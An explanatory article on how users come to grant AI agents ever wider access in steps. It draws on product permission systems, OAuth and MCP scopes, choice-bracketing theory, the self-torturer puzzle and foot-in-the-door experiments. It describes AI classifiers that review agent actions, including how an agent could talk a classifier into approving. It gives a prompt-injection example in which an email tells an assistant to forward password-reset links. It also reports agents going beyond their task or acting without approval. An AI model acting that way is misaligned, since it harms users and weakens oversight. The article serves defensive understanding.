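# Foot-in-the-door compliance and permission creep in granting AI agents access

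## How AI agents come to be granted access in steps

Foot-in-the-door compliance is the tendency of people to agree more readily to a large request once they have agreed to a small one. Permission creep is the growth of a program's access beyond what its user needs, or would choose on reviewing the whole. Psychologists have studied the first since the 1960s, and the second is an old complaint in computer security. AI agents bring the two together, because an agent becomes more useful with every account it can reach, and it usually gains that reach through a series of separate requests. ("Foot-in-the-door" also names a family of attacks on language models, which are a different matter.)

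An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands, sending messages or buying things. It needs permissions to take these actions. A permission is a user's authorization for software to use a resource or perform a kind of action, and its scope is the named range of access it covers, such as reading a calendar.

A user can expand an AI agent's access in two ways. The first is to give it more resources, such as files, email and other accounts, passwords that open further accounts, or a payment card. The second is to let it do more with those resources without asking. For example, an assistant that sends email on its own initiative has access to the same mailbox as one that shows its user every message first, but it can do more before anyone checks. Products tend to have separate controls for resources and for freedom to act, so a user has to look in several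 places to see everything an agent can do.

### One user, four grants

A hypothetical user, Ruth, starts using a personal assistant in March. She asks what her week looks like, the assistant asks to read her calendar, and she agrees. In April she wants the address of a restaurant that a friend emailed her, so the assistant asks to read her inbox. By May it is drafting her replies. It shows her each one before sending, and after a few weeks of pressing "Allow" she presses "Always allow". In June it finds her a cheaper train ticket and asks for a payment card. She confirms the first few purchases with her fingerprint, then lets it spend up to €50 at a time without confirmation.

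Each of these requests was ordinary and came with a task, and by the time the next one arrived, the last had worked out well. But Ruth's assistant can now read years of private mail, write to anyone in her name and spend her money, mostly with nobody watching. This is its accumulated access, meaning everything a system may do under all the permissions it has received so far. Ruth answered staged requests, which are made in several steps over time. A full request would have covered all of this access at once.

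There are two ways to ask whether staging the requests changed Ruth's answers. The first is to ask whether she would have refused if the assistant had opened in March, with no earlier grants, by asking to spend €50 at a time without confirmation. The second is to ask whether she would have refused a single screen in March that listed calendar, inbox, sending and spending together. She might see little harm in a small allowance for an assistant that knows nothing else about her and still balk at the full list, so answering one question does not settle the other. Experiments on the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people agree to a large request more often after accepting a small one, test the first question, while permission creep is mostly about the second.

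A refusal in March would not prove that her consent in June was a mistake, either, because by June she had three months' experience with the assistant. Joe Sullivan, a former chief security officer of Facebook, advises people trying out agents to "start narrow" and widen access only as the agent earns trust, according to The News International's *Your new AI agent wants your passwords, should you say yes?* (2026). Someone who follows that advice may well end up, for good reasons, granting access she would have refused at the outset. The documentation of current products shows how such requests reach people but contains no measurements of either comparison.

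### Approval prompts and standing rules

The smallest step is the approval prompt, a message asking the user to allow or deny one action before the agent takes it. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer, and in its Manual mode it asks for approval before most such actions. In Anthropic's example, the agent is about to run a project's tests, and the user sees the command and four possible answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands that begin this way; yes, and switch to auto mode; no. Only the first and last answers are limited to this command. The second creates a standing rule, a setting that allows, blocks or requires approval for a whole class of future actions. The third lets software decide most later approvals.

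A rule that a user saves from such a prompt applies to every later session in the same project, whereas an approval for editing files lapses when the session ends. Claude Code offers the option to save only when the prompt can display everything that option would allow. This is a safeguard, but a single click can still save up to five rules when a command has several parts. How much a rule allows depends on where its wildcard falls. For example, "git log" followed by a wildcard lets the agent look through a project's history, while "git" followed by a wildcard lets it do anything that git, the version-control program, can do.

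Other companies offer a similar choice. xAI lets users of its Bots choose "Allow once", "Always allow" (which can save a matching rule), or "Deny". For apps connected to ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, and allow all actions. The card that appears before an action can include an offer to move up a level, either to automatic approval of low-risk actions or to "Always allow". OpenAI does not offer "Always allow" to members of managed workspaces or for actions that need additional safety review. The standard account-wide setting does not include "Allow all actions", which may be available only for a single app or account.

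These options seem to be recent. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and examined five commercial agents by hand in late May and early June. At that time, ChatGPT's chat mode required explicit approval for every action governed by a permission, and they found no way to give it in advance.

### Letting software approve

People become less attentive to approval prompts as the prompts repeat, an effect called approval fatigue. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Both Anthropic and OpenAI have responded by moving much of the reviewing to a second AI system.

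Anthropic's documentation describes several permission modes for Claude Code. In plan mode, the agent reads files and proposes changes but does not edit the project's code. In Manual mode, it asks before making changes. A mode for accepting edits lets it change, move and delete files in the working folder without asking, while a "don't ask" mode blocks any action that would otherwise require a prompt. The most permissive mode, bypassPermissions, removes almost all prompts and checks, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated machines.

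Auto mode lies between asking and bypassing. A separate model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place, and the decisions follow a fixed order:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own allow, ask and deny rules. It suspends any allow rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.
2. It lets through read-only actions and edits inside the working folder, with exceptions for sensitive locations.
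3. It sends nearly everything else, mainly shell commands and network operations, to the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, prompts to the user resume.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. In the requests that Claude Code itself sends, it does not receive the contents of files and web pages that the agent has read, so hostile instructions planted there cannot affect it directly. It also does not receive the agent's commentary. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that an agent could otherwise talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier.

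Anthropic's current rules define approval narrowly. If the classifier blocks a force-push, a command that overwrites a project's shared history, the user's approval must name what makes the action dangerous, such as the branch. Replying that the agent "can force-push" is not enough to lift the block. The approval covers only that action unless the user says it should continue to apply.

An earlier version of the classifier applied a broader standard of consent. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases of overreach, in which an agent went beyond the task the user gave it, and the classifier let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said, or an earlier approval of a similar action, as covering the new one. An earlier approval could therefore count as consent to a larger action that the user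 never saw. The sample was small, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Its miss rate on synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%.

Users originally had to opt in to auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it in March as a research preview for one type of plan. In August it became the default for new sessions on most subscriptions. In current versions, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan, unless the user or an administrator has set something else. A programmer who took up Claude Code in 2025 may have moved from single approvals to saved rules and then to auto mode. One who installs it now starts in auto mode and sees a notice. The default is not a staged request, because the new user has no earlier, smaller agreement to be consistent with.

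In auto mode, users still grant some access in smaller steps. The first time the agent's file tools try to read something outside the working folder, Claude Code prompts the user for permission, and one option allows all such reads from then on.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox that limits which files and network addresses it can reach, and it requests approval to go outside. With Auto-review switched on, a separate agent answers those requests. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox's boundary does stay the same, but a person decides less often. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual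 approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals Codex carried on by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask a person.

Codex also has an unusually narrow override. A user can approve one refused action for one retry, and the reviewer may still refuse it.

OpenAI requires an extra step before users can choose the more permissive modes. According to OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its page on permissions, the ChatGPT desktop app always offers the mode that asks for approval. Auto-review and full access appear in the menu only after the user enables them in the settings, and enabling a mode does not select it.

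### Connecting accounts to a personal agent

Agents for the general public gain most of their access one account at a time. OpenAI's Dots, personal agents that launched in September 2026, have their own computer and can use any apps the user connects. The user also chooses what a dot may do unprompted, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. To connect an app to ChatGPT, the user must sign in with the app's provider and review the requested permissions.

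Dots gained the ability to make purchases two months after the launch. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) describes a digital wallet that gives the agent a payment token in place of the card number. The user reviews the items and the total, picks the card and approves the purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint. OpenAI expects users to delegate more of this over time. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that in December the wallet reached American subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan, and Dots became able to sign in to websites through a password manager. For someone who adopted a dot in September, access came in steps partly because of the release schedule, since the wallet did not exist yet.

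Meta's personal AI agent, Muse, launched in September 2026 (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*) and runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud. It can connect to services including Google Workspace, Ticketmaster, Spotify and Apple Health, and Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* notes that what it can do depends on how much access a person gives it. Users set permissions for each service, so they can give Muse access to their email without letting it send any, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta just launched an AI that can actually run your life online*. Muse asks before it sends an email or buys something, and a second agent, Sentinel, checks its actions before they reach the internet. Fast Company Middle East reports that Muse can also use stored passwords without seeing them, which protects the passwords but still gives the agent access to the accounts.

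AI agents often request access to a new account in the middle of a task. If a task for Gemini Agent needs an app that the user has not connected, Gemini asks the user to connect it then, according to Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*. The request for access to Ruth's inbox in April also came during a task. She was already waiting for an answer and would not have received it if she had refused.

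Taking access back is more awkward than granting it. In ChatGPT, lowering an app's permission level does not disconnect the app or revoke access the provider has already granted; OpenAI directs users to disconnect the account separately. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw a folder permission within the app. New sessions began without the permission, but old ones stayed in the history and still had it when reopened. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permissions to set. It opened Gmail without approval, while ChatGPT's chat mode needed approval.

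### How software asks for more: OAuth and the Model Context Protocol

Many of these connections rely on OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access to an account at another company without sharing the password. The program sends the user to a page run by the account provider, which lists the scopes, or permissions, the program wants. If the user agrees, the provider issues a token, a string of characters that gives the program access only within those scopes. According to Notebookcheck, OpenAI lists each Gmail scope that ChatGPT requests. Gmail has separate scopes for reading and sending, so an assistant can have permission to read email without permission to send it.

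Google's guidance to developers recommends incremental authorization, which means requesting each scope when the program first needs it. In its example, a music-mixing app might need only the user's name at sign-in, and it should ask for access to Google Drive when the user first wants to save a mix there. Developers can combine the new grant with earlier ones, and the resulting token then covers everything the user has agreed to so far. Revoking a combined token removes all of its scopes, which gives a user who regrets only the latest grant a reason to leave it in place.

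The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, builds the same sequence into its authorization rules. In the November 2025 version, if a request exceeds the token's scopes, the server can return an error naming the scopes required. The application then asks the user to authorize the larger set and tries again. The protocol's security guidance advises developers to start with a minimal set for low-risk reading and request more when the agent first attempts something privileged. Most of its reasons concern security, such as limiting the damage from a stolen token. But the guidance also warns that users decline consent screens that list too many scopes. This warning uses the whole-package comparison as a design assumption, without offering data for it. Developers can read it as a reason to protect users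 or as a way to get more of them to agree.

### Least privilege and the order of asking

All of this advice rests on least privilege, the security principle that a program should hold only the access its present task needs. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in 1975. The case for it is stronger for agents than for ordinary software, because an agent can misunderstand an instruction or obey a stranger's instruction hidden in an email or a web page, an attack known as prompt injection. In either case, the agent's access limits the damage it can do. Asking for access only when a task needs it also helps users, who can judge a request for inbox access better when they can see the reason for it than when it appears on a setup screen with a dozen other items.

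The problem is that an agent that asks for as little access as possible at each moment will make a small request first and larger ones later, when the person has already agreed to something. Compliance researchers deliberately use this sequence to raise the rate of agreement. A designer who follows the security advice faithfully could therefore ship nearly the same prompts as one who wants to extract as much access as possible.

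Least privilege and staged asking would differ in what happens after the task. Least privilege limits access to what the present task needs, so access should shrink again when the need has passed. Staged asking by itself only controls how access is added. Research prototypes are weak at removing access too. Of the 21 systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Two more systems learn from the user's answers during a task and give no way to prevent or undo this learning, on the assumption that a single decision holds for all later circumstances.

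The prototypes ask users fewer questions. Five predict a policy from the request and its context instead of asking the user for one. Another, MiniScope, computes the smallest sufficient set of privileges. None of the 21 systems Michael and Roesner examined combined low effort for the user, formally defined policies and enforcement that does not depend on an AI's judgment. The commercial agents mostly left users to choose between frequent prompts and an AI reviewer they could barely inspect. The Claude chatbot mixed the two. With email drafts set to "Needs approval", the agent sometimes created a draft without asking, which the researchers reproduced at least three times in June and July 2026. A user in that position may believe she is still at an early step in granting access when the product has already moved her to a later one.

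### Who starts the widening

In most of the examples so far, the agent or the product proposed the wider access. Gemini asks for the missing app, and Claude Code adds "Yes, and switch to auto mode" to a prompt about a single command. But users also widen access without being asked. Trębacz and colleagues found that OpenAI's approval rules frustrated people, some of whom switched to full access. They also found that a sizable minority of internal users had written rules allowing every command that begins with "python". Since a Python command can do almost anything, such a rule removes most of the limits on the agent. Anthropic has found the same habit among its users.

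The two kinds of widening need different explanations. The foot-in-the-door effect is about how people answer requests, so it can explain why a user says yes to Gemini's question. It doesn't directly explain why a programmer adds a rule to a settings file to stop the interruptions, which is more likely due to convenience and approval fatigue. Fewer or better-spaced requests might help with the first kind, while the second needs fewer pointless prompts or limits on how broad a user's own rule can be.

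"Don't ask again" falls somewhere between the two. The product provides the button and writes the rule, but it is the user who is tired of being asked. A log that records only the click can't show whether the user was persuaded by the offer or was already looking for the button.

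## Theory: when small grants add up to more than a person would accept at once

A user can end up giving an agent more access than she would accept at once, even if nobody has persuaded her of anything. This can happen simply because she judges each grant separately and the grants are more dangerous together than apart.

Suppose an assistant asks for four permissions, one at a time. Each brings the user a benefit of 10 and an expected loss of 4 (the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability), so each looks like a gain of 6 on its own. But every pair of permissions the assistant holds together adds another expected loss of 5.

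| Permission | Value judged on its own | Value counting access already held | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| 2 | +6 | +1 | +7 |
| 3 | +6 | −4 | +3 |
| 4 | +6 | −9 | −6 |

The third permission forms a pair with each of the two the assistant already has, so it adds a loss of 14 and a benefit of only 10. All four permissions form six pairs, whose combined loss of 30 exceeds the permissions' apparent net gain of 24.

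A user who ignores combinations accepts all four permissions, because each looks worth +6, and ends at −6. A user who counts the access she has already granted stops after two, at +7. A user who is asked for all four at once, and counts the combinations, refuses. All three would accept the fourth permission if it were the only one requested, since alone it is worth +6. An experiment that measured only that last step would therefore find no foot-in-the-door effect, even though permission creep had left the first user 13 points worse off than if she had stopped at two.

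All this assumes that seeing the four items together makes the user think about how they combine. If she just adds up four sixes, she accepts the package too, and asking for the items one at a time makes no difference.

### Judging choices one at a time

Economists say people bracket narrowly when they judge linked choices separately, and broadly when they judge them jointly. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2020) describes a classic demonstration by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People had to choose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and also between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss. Together these amount to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The other two options together offer a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which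 is $10 better in either case. When Tversky and Kahneman presented the two combinations as single lotteries, everyone chose the better one.

The effect was weaker with real money. In a later study by Rabin and Weizsäcker, 28% chose the worse pair and 11% chose the better one. Ellis and Freeman ran experiments on investing, sharing money and shopping for fictitious goods, and classified 73% of their subjects as narrow bracketers and 14% as broad. But on a stricter test, around half of the subjects fitted neither description.

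These subjects saw all the parts of each decision at once. Requests for access can arrive months apart, which probably makes them harder to judge together. But people may think more carefully about their own inbox than about a laboratory lottery.

Bracketing does not always matter. *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers* (2021) characterizes the preferences for which narrow and broad bracketing always lead to the same choices. Roughly, each option must add the same value whatever else is chosen. In the example above, the loss from each pair would be zero. The four permissions, worth +6 each, would then be worth accepting singly or together, and staging the requests would do no harm. The concern about staged requests therefore depends heavily on whether permissions held together cause losses that they don't cause separately.

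### Why reading and sending mail combine

Ruth's assistant gained read access to her inbox in April. Suppose an attacker sends her an email telling the assistant to forward any password-reset messages to a given address, then delete them. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) uses nearly the same example.

If the assistant can only read mail, it might try to obey the attacker's message, but it can't pass anything on unless it can also open web addresses, which can carry data out. If it can only send mail, it never sees the attacker's message and has no private messages to leak. With both permissions, it can send the attacker the password reset links for Ruth's other accounts, and the attacker can take them over. Ruth had a good chance of noticing while she checked each email before it went out, but after she pressed "Always allow" in May, emails went out unchecked.

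The trifecta in Willison's title is access to private data, exposure to content that an outsider can control, and the ability to communicate externally. Permission to read an inbox provides the first two at once. The extra risk from combining two permissions therefore depends on the pair. Calendar access and a music account may add almost nothing to each other's risk, while reading and sending mail add a great deal.

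Access can also combine across several agents. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, treats one agent as able to influence another if their permissions span a large enough part of the organization to matter and either the first can write to something the second reads or the two can exchange messages. An agent's effective reach then includes whatever the agents it can influence are permitted to do. This measure is deliberately cautious because it counts possible routes of influence, even if no attack has used them. It also assigns zero distance between two permissions on the same resource, so it mostly leaves cases like reading and sending mail from one mailbox to other controls. Parisel's general point is that permissions can each look innocuous but be risky together, and a review that takes them one by one will miss this.

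Even a user who accounts for combinations can grant too much access if she never reconsiders earlier permissions. Suppose she has granted two permissions with a total value of +7, and the assistant asks for a third worth 15 on its own. The third forms a pair with each of the first two, which reduces the value it adds to 5. She sensibly accepts, bringing the total to 12. Giving up one of the old permissions as well would raise the total to 16, but the assistant's request to add access doesn't include that option.

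### When staging protects the user

Staged requests can also leave people better off. Suppose an assistant asks a busy person for access to her inbox, contacts, location and browsing history. Inbox access is worth +15 to her. The developer would like the other three, but she has little use for them, and each is worth −2 to her. Combining the permissions causes no further loss. If she has to accept or refuse all four together, she accepts, because the package is worth +9. If the assistant asks for them separately, she grants only inbox access and gets the full 15.

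In this case the package harms her because she cannot accept part of it. A request for everything at once would also get her to +15 if she could answer each item separately. In the earlier example, separate answers would let a careful user pick two permissions and reach +7, whereas the all-or-nothing package would leave her with nothing. The outcome therefore depends on both when the requests arrive and whether the user can answer them separately. Comparing staged requests with a single "Accept all" button changes both at once.

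Refusing a package also doesn't show that it was a bad deal. If the user turns down the +9 package because the screen looks long and alarming, she loses a useful assistant. A high refusal rate for full requests would show that people dislike them, but showing that staged requests had led people into a mistake would take more evidence.

### Why grants might rise over time

If usage records showed that people grant an agent more access the longer they use it, several explanations would fit, some much less worrying than others.

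One explanation from research on compliance is that a user who has let an assistant read her mail may come to see herself as someone who trusts assistants, or may want to act consistently with what she has already agreed to. Experiments have tested both ideas by following a small request with a large one. If either is right, asking for access in stages would itself be a cause of her later agreement.

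Approval fatigue could also raise the rate of agreement. Michael and Roesner note from earlier research that users often grant too much when prompts overwhelm them. Fatigue could explain why Ruth pressed "Always allow" after weeks of approving emails, but it doesn't explain well why she handed over a payment card in June. Fatigue develops after many prompts, and she had received only a handful of requests of that size.

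Alternatively, the user's reference point may have shifted. In March, Ruth would have compared an assistant that could spend her money with one that had no access at all. In June, she compared it with an assistant that was already reading and answering her mail, so the extra step looked smaller. This could happen without any change in how she saw herself.

The purpose of a request may also be clearer later on, as it was for Ruth once her assistant had found the cheaper train ticket. She may have made a better-informed decision about her card, or she may just have wanted the ticket.

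The average acceptance rate can rise even when no one's behavior changes. Suppose a product has 50 cautious users who accept 20% of requests and 50 relaxed users who accept 80%. The average is 50%. If 40 of the cautious users stop using the product, the average among those who remain is 70%, although none of them has changed. A company that looks only at its long-term users could easily mistake this increase for growing trust.

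Finally, users may have learned that the agent is reliable. This is the most reassuring explanation, but it can be hard to separate from the others, because a programmer who has stopped reading the prompts may have good reason to trust the agent and also be tired of the prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews with software practitioners and a follow-up survey, found that how closely practitioners monitor an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, how much time they have and how tired they are.

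### What twenty clean tasks can teach

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much trust a good record can justify. Suppose Ruth is 80% confident at first that her assistant is reliable, meaning that it makes an error in 1% of tasks. Otherwise it is unreliable and makes an error in 10% of tasks. The assistant then completes 20 tasks without an error.

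A reliable assistant would do this with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. An unreliable one would do it with probability 0.90²⁰, or about 0.12. The probability that hers is reliable is now

(0.8 × 0.82) ÷ (0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.12) ≈ 0.96.

This can be a good reason for her to change her decision. The chance of an error on the next task has fallen from 2.8% at the start to about 1.3% now. If a new permission saves her €2 per task and each error costs €100, the expected loss per task has fallen from €2.80 to about €1.30. She should have refused the permission in March and should accept it in June, so being asked in stages has not misled her.

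Learning should also lower a user's trust when an agent makes mistakes. One error among the 20 tasks would have brought her confidence down to about 0.71, below where it began. People do seem to react this way. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports that users are significantly less willing to grant permissions after an agent makes a mistake, which fatigue alone would not explain. The paper describes granting permissions as a continuous process of trust evaluation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes applying the same logic to access an agent already has, so that it lasts only while the agent keeps meeting the required measures of trust.

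However, the calculation assumes that the 20 tasks resemble later ones, which is doubtful. Looking up appointments does not test whether an assistant will resist a hostile email or spend money sensibly. If reliable and unreliable assistants were equally good at looking up appointments, 20 lookups without an error would leave Ruth's confidence at 80%. Rare failures are also easy to miss, since an agent that does something disastrous once in 1,000 tasks has a 98% chance of completing 20 without incident. And Ruth can count only the errors she notices, so she may miss a misfiled message.

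Wider access also makes errors more harmful. Enough confidence in an agent to justify letting it draft emails may not be enough to justify letting it send them without review, even if the agent is just as accurate at both.

### The self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn devised an extreme case in which reasonable steps lead to an unreasonable result. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994), a person wears a medical device that passes electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he can try out the settings freely, and then he must either stay where he was or move up by one. Each move earns him $10,000, and he can never go back down. He cannot feel the difference between neighboring settings, so every week he seems to have a good reason to move up. By the end he is in such pain that he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

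Nobody is manipulating the self-torturer, and he isn't tired or misinformed. If his case is coherent, people could gradually grant access that they regret, even without any of the psychological weaknesses that compliance researchers study. Philosophers disagree about where he goes wrong.

Quinn's own answer was that the self-torturer should choose a sensible stopping point at the start and stick to it. Michael Bratman also defends sticking to a plan, because the self-torturer can expect to regret abandoning it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains. For an agent's user, this would mean deciding at the start how much access the assistant may ever have. But White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects that this cannot explain the mistake of someone who never made a plan, and most users presumably have not made one. White instead judges each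 choice by the plans it would have been reasonable to adopt at the start, whether or not the person adopted one.

Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, doubt that a plan is needed. Someone who plans to stop at setting 25 but stops at 26 gets more money and no noticeable extra pain, so it is hard to see what she has done wrong. They compare avoiding a painful life to writing a book. No single hour of work is essential, but a person who always finds something better to do will never finish. On their account, a pattern of choices can be irrational even if no single choice is. A rational person must stop somewhere acceptable, and she is free to do so even when one more step looks better.

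Tenenbaum and Raffman also insist that any solution must allow a person to accept a single step when no others will follow, but require her to stop before the end of a series. The example of the four permissions gives the same result, since the last permission is acceptable alone but the package is not. They add a variant in which the self-torturer forgets the earlier steps and has no reason to expect later ones, so he seems blameless when he reaches the highest setting. A permission screen that shows only the new request, and not what the agent can already do, puts its user in a similar position.

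Defenders of standard choice theory reply that at least one of the steps must be a mistake. Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, point out that some steps must feel different when the person goes through the settings in order, since otherwise setting 1,000 would be as painless as setting 0. They suggest that people simplify such choices by ignoring any dimension on which two options look similar. Each increase in pain seems negligible but the money does not, so people decide based on the money. When they compare the first setting with the last, the pain they had ignored becomes decisive. The same could happen when people grant an agent access, if the benefit of each request is clear and the added risk is small.

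Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, likewise argues that there is a best setting, after which the next $10,000 is not worth the added pain. Since nobody can identify that setting in advance, Budolfson advises continuing until one can tell that one has passed it, and then stopping.

Which reply fits best probably depends on the size of the steps. When an assistant asks for a few large permissions, one approval may well be an identifiable mistake, like the third in the example above. Tenenbaum and Raffman's account is more convincing for the hundreds of small approvals that a coding agent may request, none of which makes much difference by itself. They treat smoking similarly, supposing that each cigarette carries a small independent chance of causing cancer. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious leak may be acceptable for any single task, but over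 1,000 independent tasks the chance of at least one leak is 63%.

Budolfson's advice is harder to apply to access than to electric shocks. The self-torturer feels the pain increase and loses little by going slightly too far. A user may notice nothing until an attacker has copied her mail, and revoking the permission will not undo that. Going a step too far is a reasonable way to find out where to stop when a mistake is minor and reversible, but it is a bad way to find out whether an agent should have unsupervised access to a bank account.

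### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could learn a good deal from an experiment with three randomly assigned groups, all new to the same assistant:

- **Staged requests:** the assistant asks for calendar access, then the inbox, then permission to send mail, and finally permission to spend money.
- **Full request:** it asks for all four on one screen. Half of the group must accept or refuse the whole package, and the other half can answer each item separately.
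- **Last step alone:** it asks only for permission to spend money.

Every group would answer the spending question in the same week and for the same task, such as buying a train ticket. Until then, the second and third groups would grant no access, but would watch the assistant complete tasks without problems in a demonstration account, as many as the first group saw. They would also answer as many routine prompts as the first group, but would choose a preference, such as a display color, instead of deciding whether to consent. The researchers would count everyone originally assigned to a group, including people who quit.

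A week later, all the participants would see a page listing everything their assistant could do. They would choose "keep" or "remove" for each permission, with no answer selected in advance and no penalty for removing one. The explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Agreement to the last step, compared with asking for it alone | Choices at the free review |
|---|---|---|
| Self-image or consistency | Higher after staged requests | Mostly keep |
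| Approval fatigue | Similar, because the groups answer equally many prompts | Remove permissions accepted without much thought |
| Shifted reference point | Higher after staged requests | Remove more, because the page shows the total |
| Justified learning | Similar, because the groups see equally many clean tasks | Mostly keep |
| Clearer purpose | Similar, because the task is the same | Keep what still has a use |
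| Departure of cautious users | No increase once the count includes people who quit | No particular pattern |

The researchers could measure how much learning and a clear purpose contribute by asking another group the spending question on the first day, before its members have seen the assistant do anything.

If the two groups agree to the last step at similar rates, a foot-in-the-door effect could still be present. A user who considers what the permissions allow in combination has more reason to refuse spending access if the assistant already reads and sends her mail, and her caution could cancel out the effect. Asking participants right after they answer what they think could go wrong would help detect this.

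## Experiments on a small request followed by a large one

Since the 1960s, psychologists have run experiments in which a person makes a small request and then a large one to one group, and only the large request to another. Dolinski (2009), in *People in a freezer*, puts the number of these experiments in the hundreds. On average, making the small request first slightly increases agreement to the large one. An AI agent's requests meet only some of the conditions that favor this effect.

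### The soap survey and the lawn sign

Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance without pressure*, reported the two experiments that gave the foot-in-the-door technique its name. Both took place in Palo Alto, California. In the first, a man telephoned housewives on behalf of a consumer group and asked eight questions about the soaps they used. Three days later he called back with a much larger request, asking each woman to let five or six men into her home for about two hours to list all her household products. The men would be free to go through her cupboards and storage places.

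Three other groups of women, also with 36 in each, received the same large request after a different first call or none:

| Before the large request | Agreed to the large request |
|---|---|
| Answered the questions about soap | 52.8% |
| Agreed to answer questions, but the caller did not ask them | 33.3% |
| Heard about the organization, with no request | 27.8% |
| No earlier call | 22.2% |

Answering the questions raised agreement by about 31 percentage points compared with a cold call. Only agreeing to answer them raised it by 11 points, a difference of four women that could easily be due to chance. Knowing the caller seems to explain little of the result, although the difference between the women who answered questions and those who only heard about the organization (19 against 10) is of borderline statistical significance.

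This experiment is closer to a permission prompt than the other, because the large request was for access to a private place. But the women only had to say yes on the telephone, and nobody came to look in their cupboards, whereas a user who presses "Allow" gives an agent access immediately.

In the second experiment, researchers went door to door and asked people to put a large, badly lettered sign reading "Drive Carefully" on their front lawns. Only 17% of a control group agreed. In four other groups, a different researcher had visited about two weeks earlier and asked people to display a small sign or sign a petition, about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Agreement to the large sign was 76% among people who had been asked to display the small safe-driving sign, and between 47% and 48% in each of the other three groups. Even a petition about the beauty of California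 therefore nearly tripled agreement to a road-safety sign. Freedman and Fraser suggested that someone who agrees to a small request may come to see himself as "the kind of person who does this sort of thing".

A post from the textbook publisher Macmillan Learning points out that the paper doesn't report nearly everyone agreeing to the small request, a detail many retellings add. The paper reports only that the groups agreed at about the same rate, and its results for the lawn sign include people who had refused the small request.

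Including people who refused the small request is the right way to measure the effect of asking, because those who agree to small requests are probably more agreeable to begin with. But it doesn't show how much of the effect depends on agreeing. Anyone studying an agent's logs could easily mistake this existing difference between users for an effect of the first request. Users who have connected their calendar will look more willing to connect their inbox than users who refused, even if the first request changed nobody's mind.

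### Why these experiments never test the package

All these percentages are for the first of the two comparisons, whether people would refuse the last step if it came alone. The researchers asked the women in the control group only about the search of their cupboards. They didn't ask any group to agree to the soap questions and the search together, and the standard experiment has kept this design ever since.

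The omission hardly matters for most favors. The soap questions were over within minutes, so a woman who later agreed to the search took on little more than the search. Someone who would refuse the search alone would be unlikely to accept it with a questionnaire added.

Permissions are different because the early ones usually stay in force, so the full set Ruth ended up with was much larger than the last permission alone. No control group in this literature has faced a comparable set.

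If an experiment found that earlier grants led people to accept a last permission they would have refused alone, many of them would probably also refuse the whole package if asked for it at once, unless the other permissions made it more attractive, as when an assistant can buy a better ticket because it can read the calendar. A finding of no effect would be much less informative, because permission creep can happen without such an effect, as in the example of the four permissions.

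### How large the effect is

Later experiments have mostly found a much smaller effect than the first two did. Three meta-analyses published between 1983 and 1986 pooled the results of many studies and found correlations of r = .09 to r = .17 between receiving a small request first and agreeing to the large one. The highest figure comes from *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (Dillard and colleagues, 1984), which describes the effect as small even under optimal conditions.

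If half the participants in an experiment receive the small request and half of all participants agree to the large one, a correlation of r = .17 means that 58.5% agree after a small request and 41.5% agree without one. At r = .09, the figures are 54.5% and 45.5%. The 1966 results correspond to correlations of about .32 for the soap questions and .59 for the matching sign.

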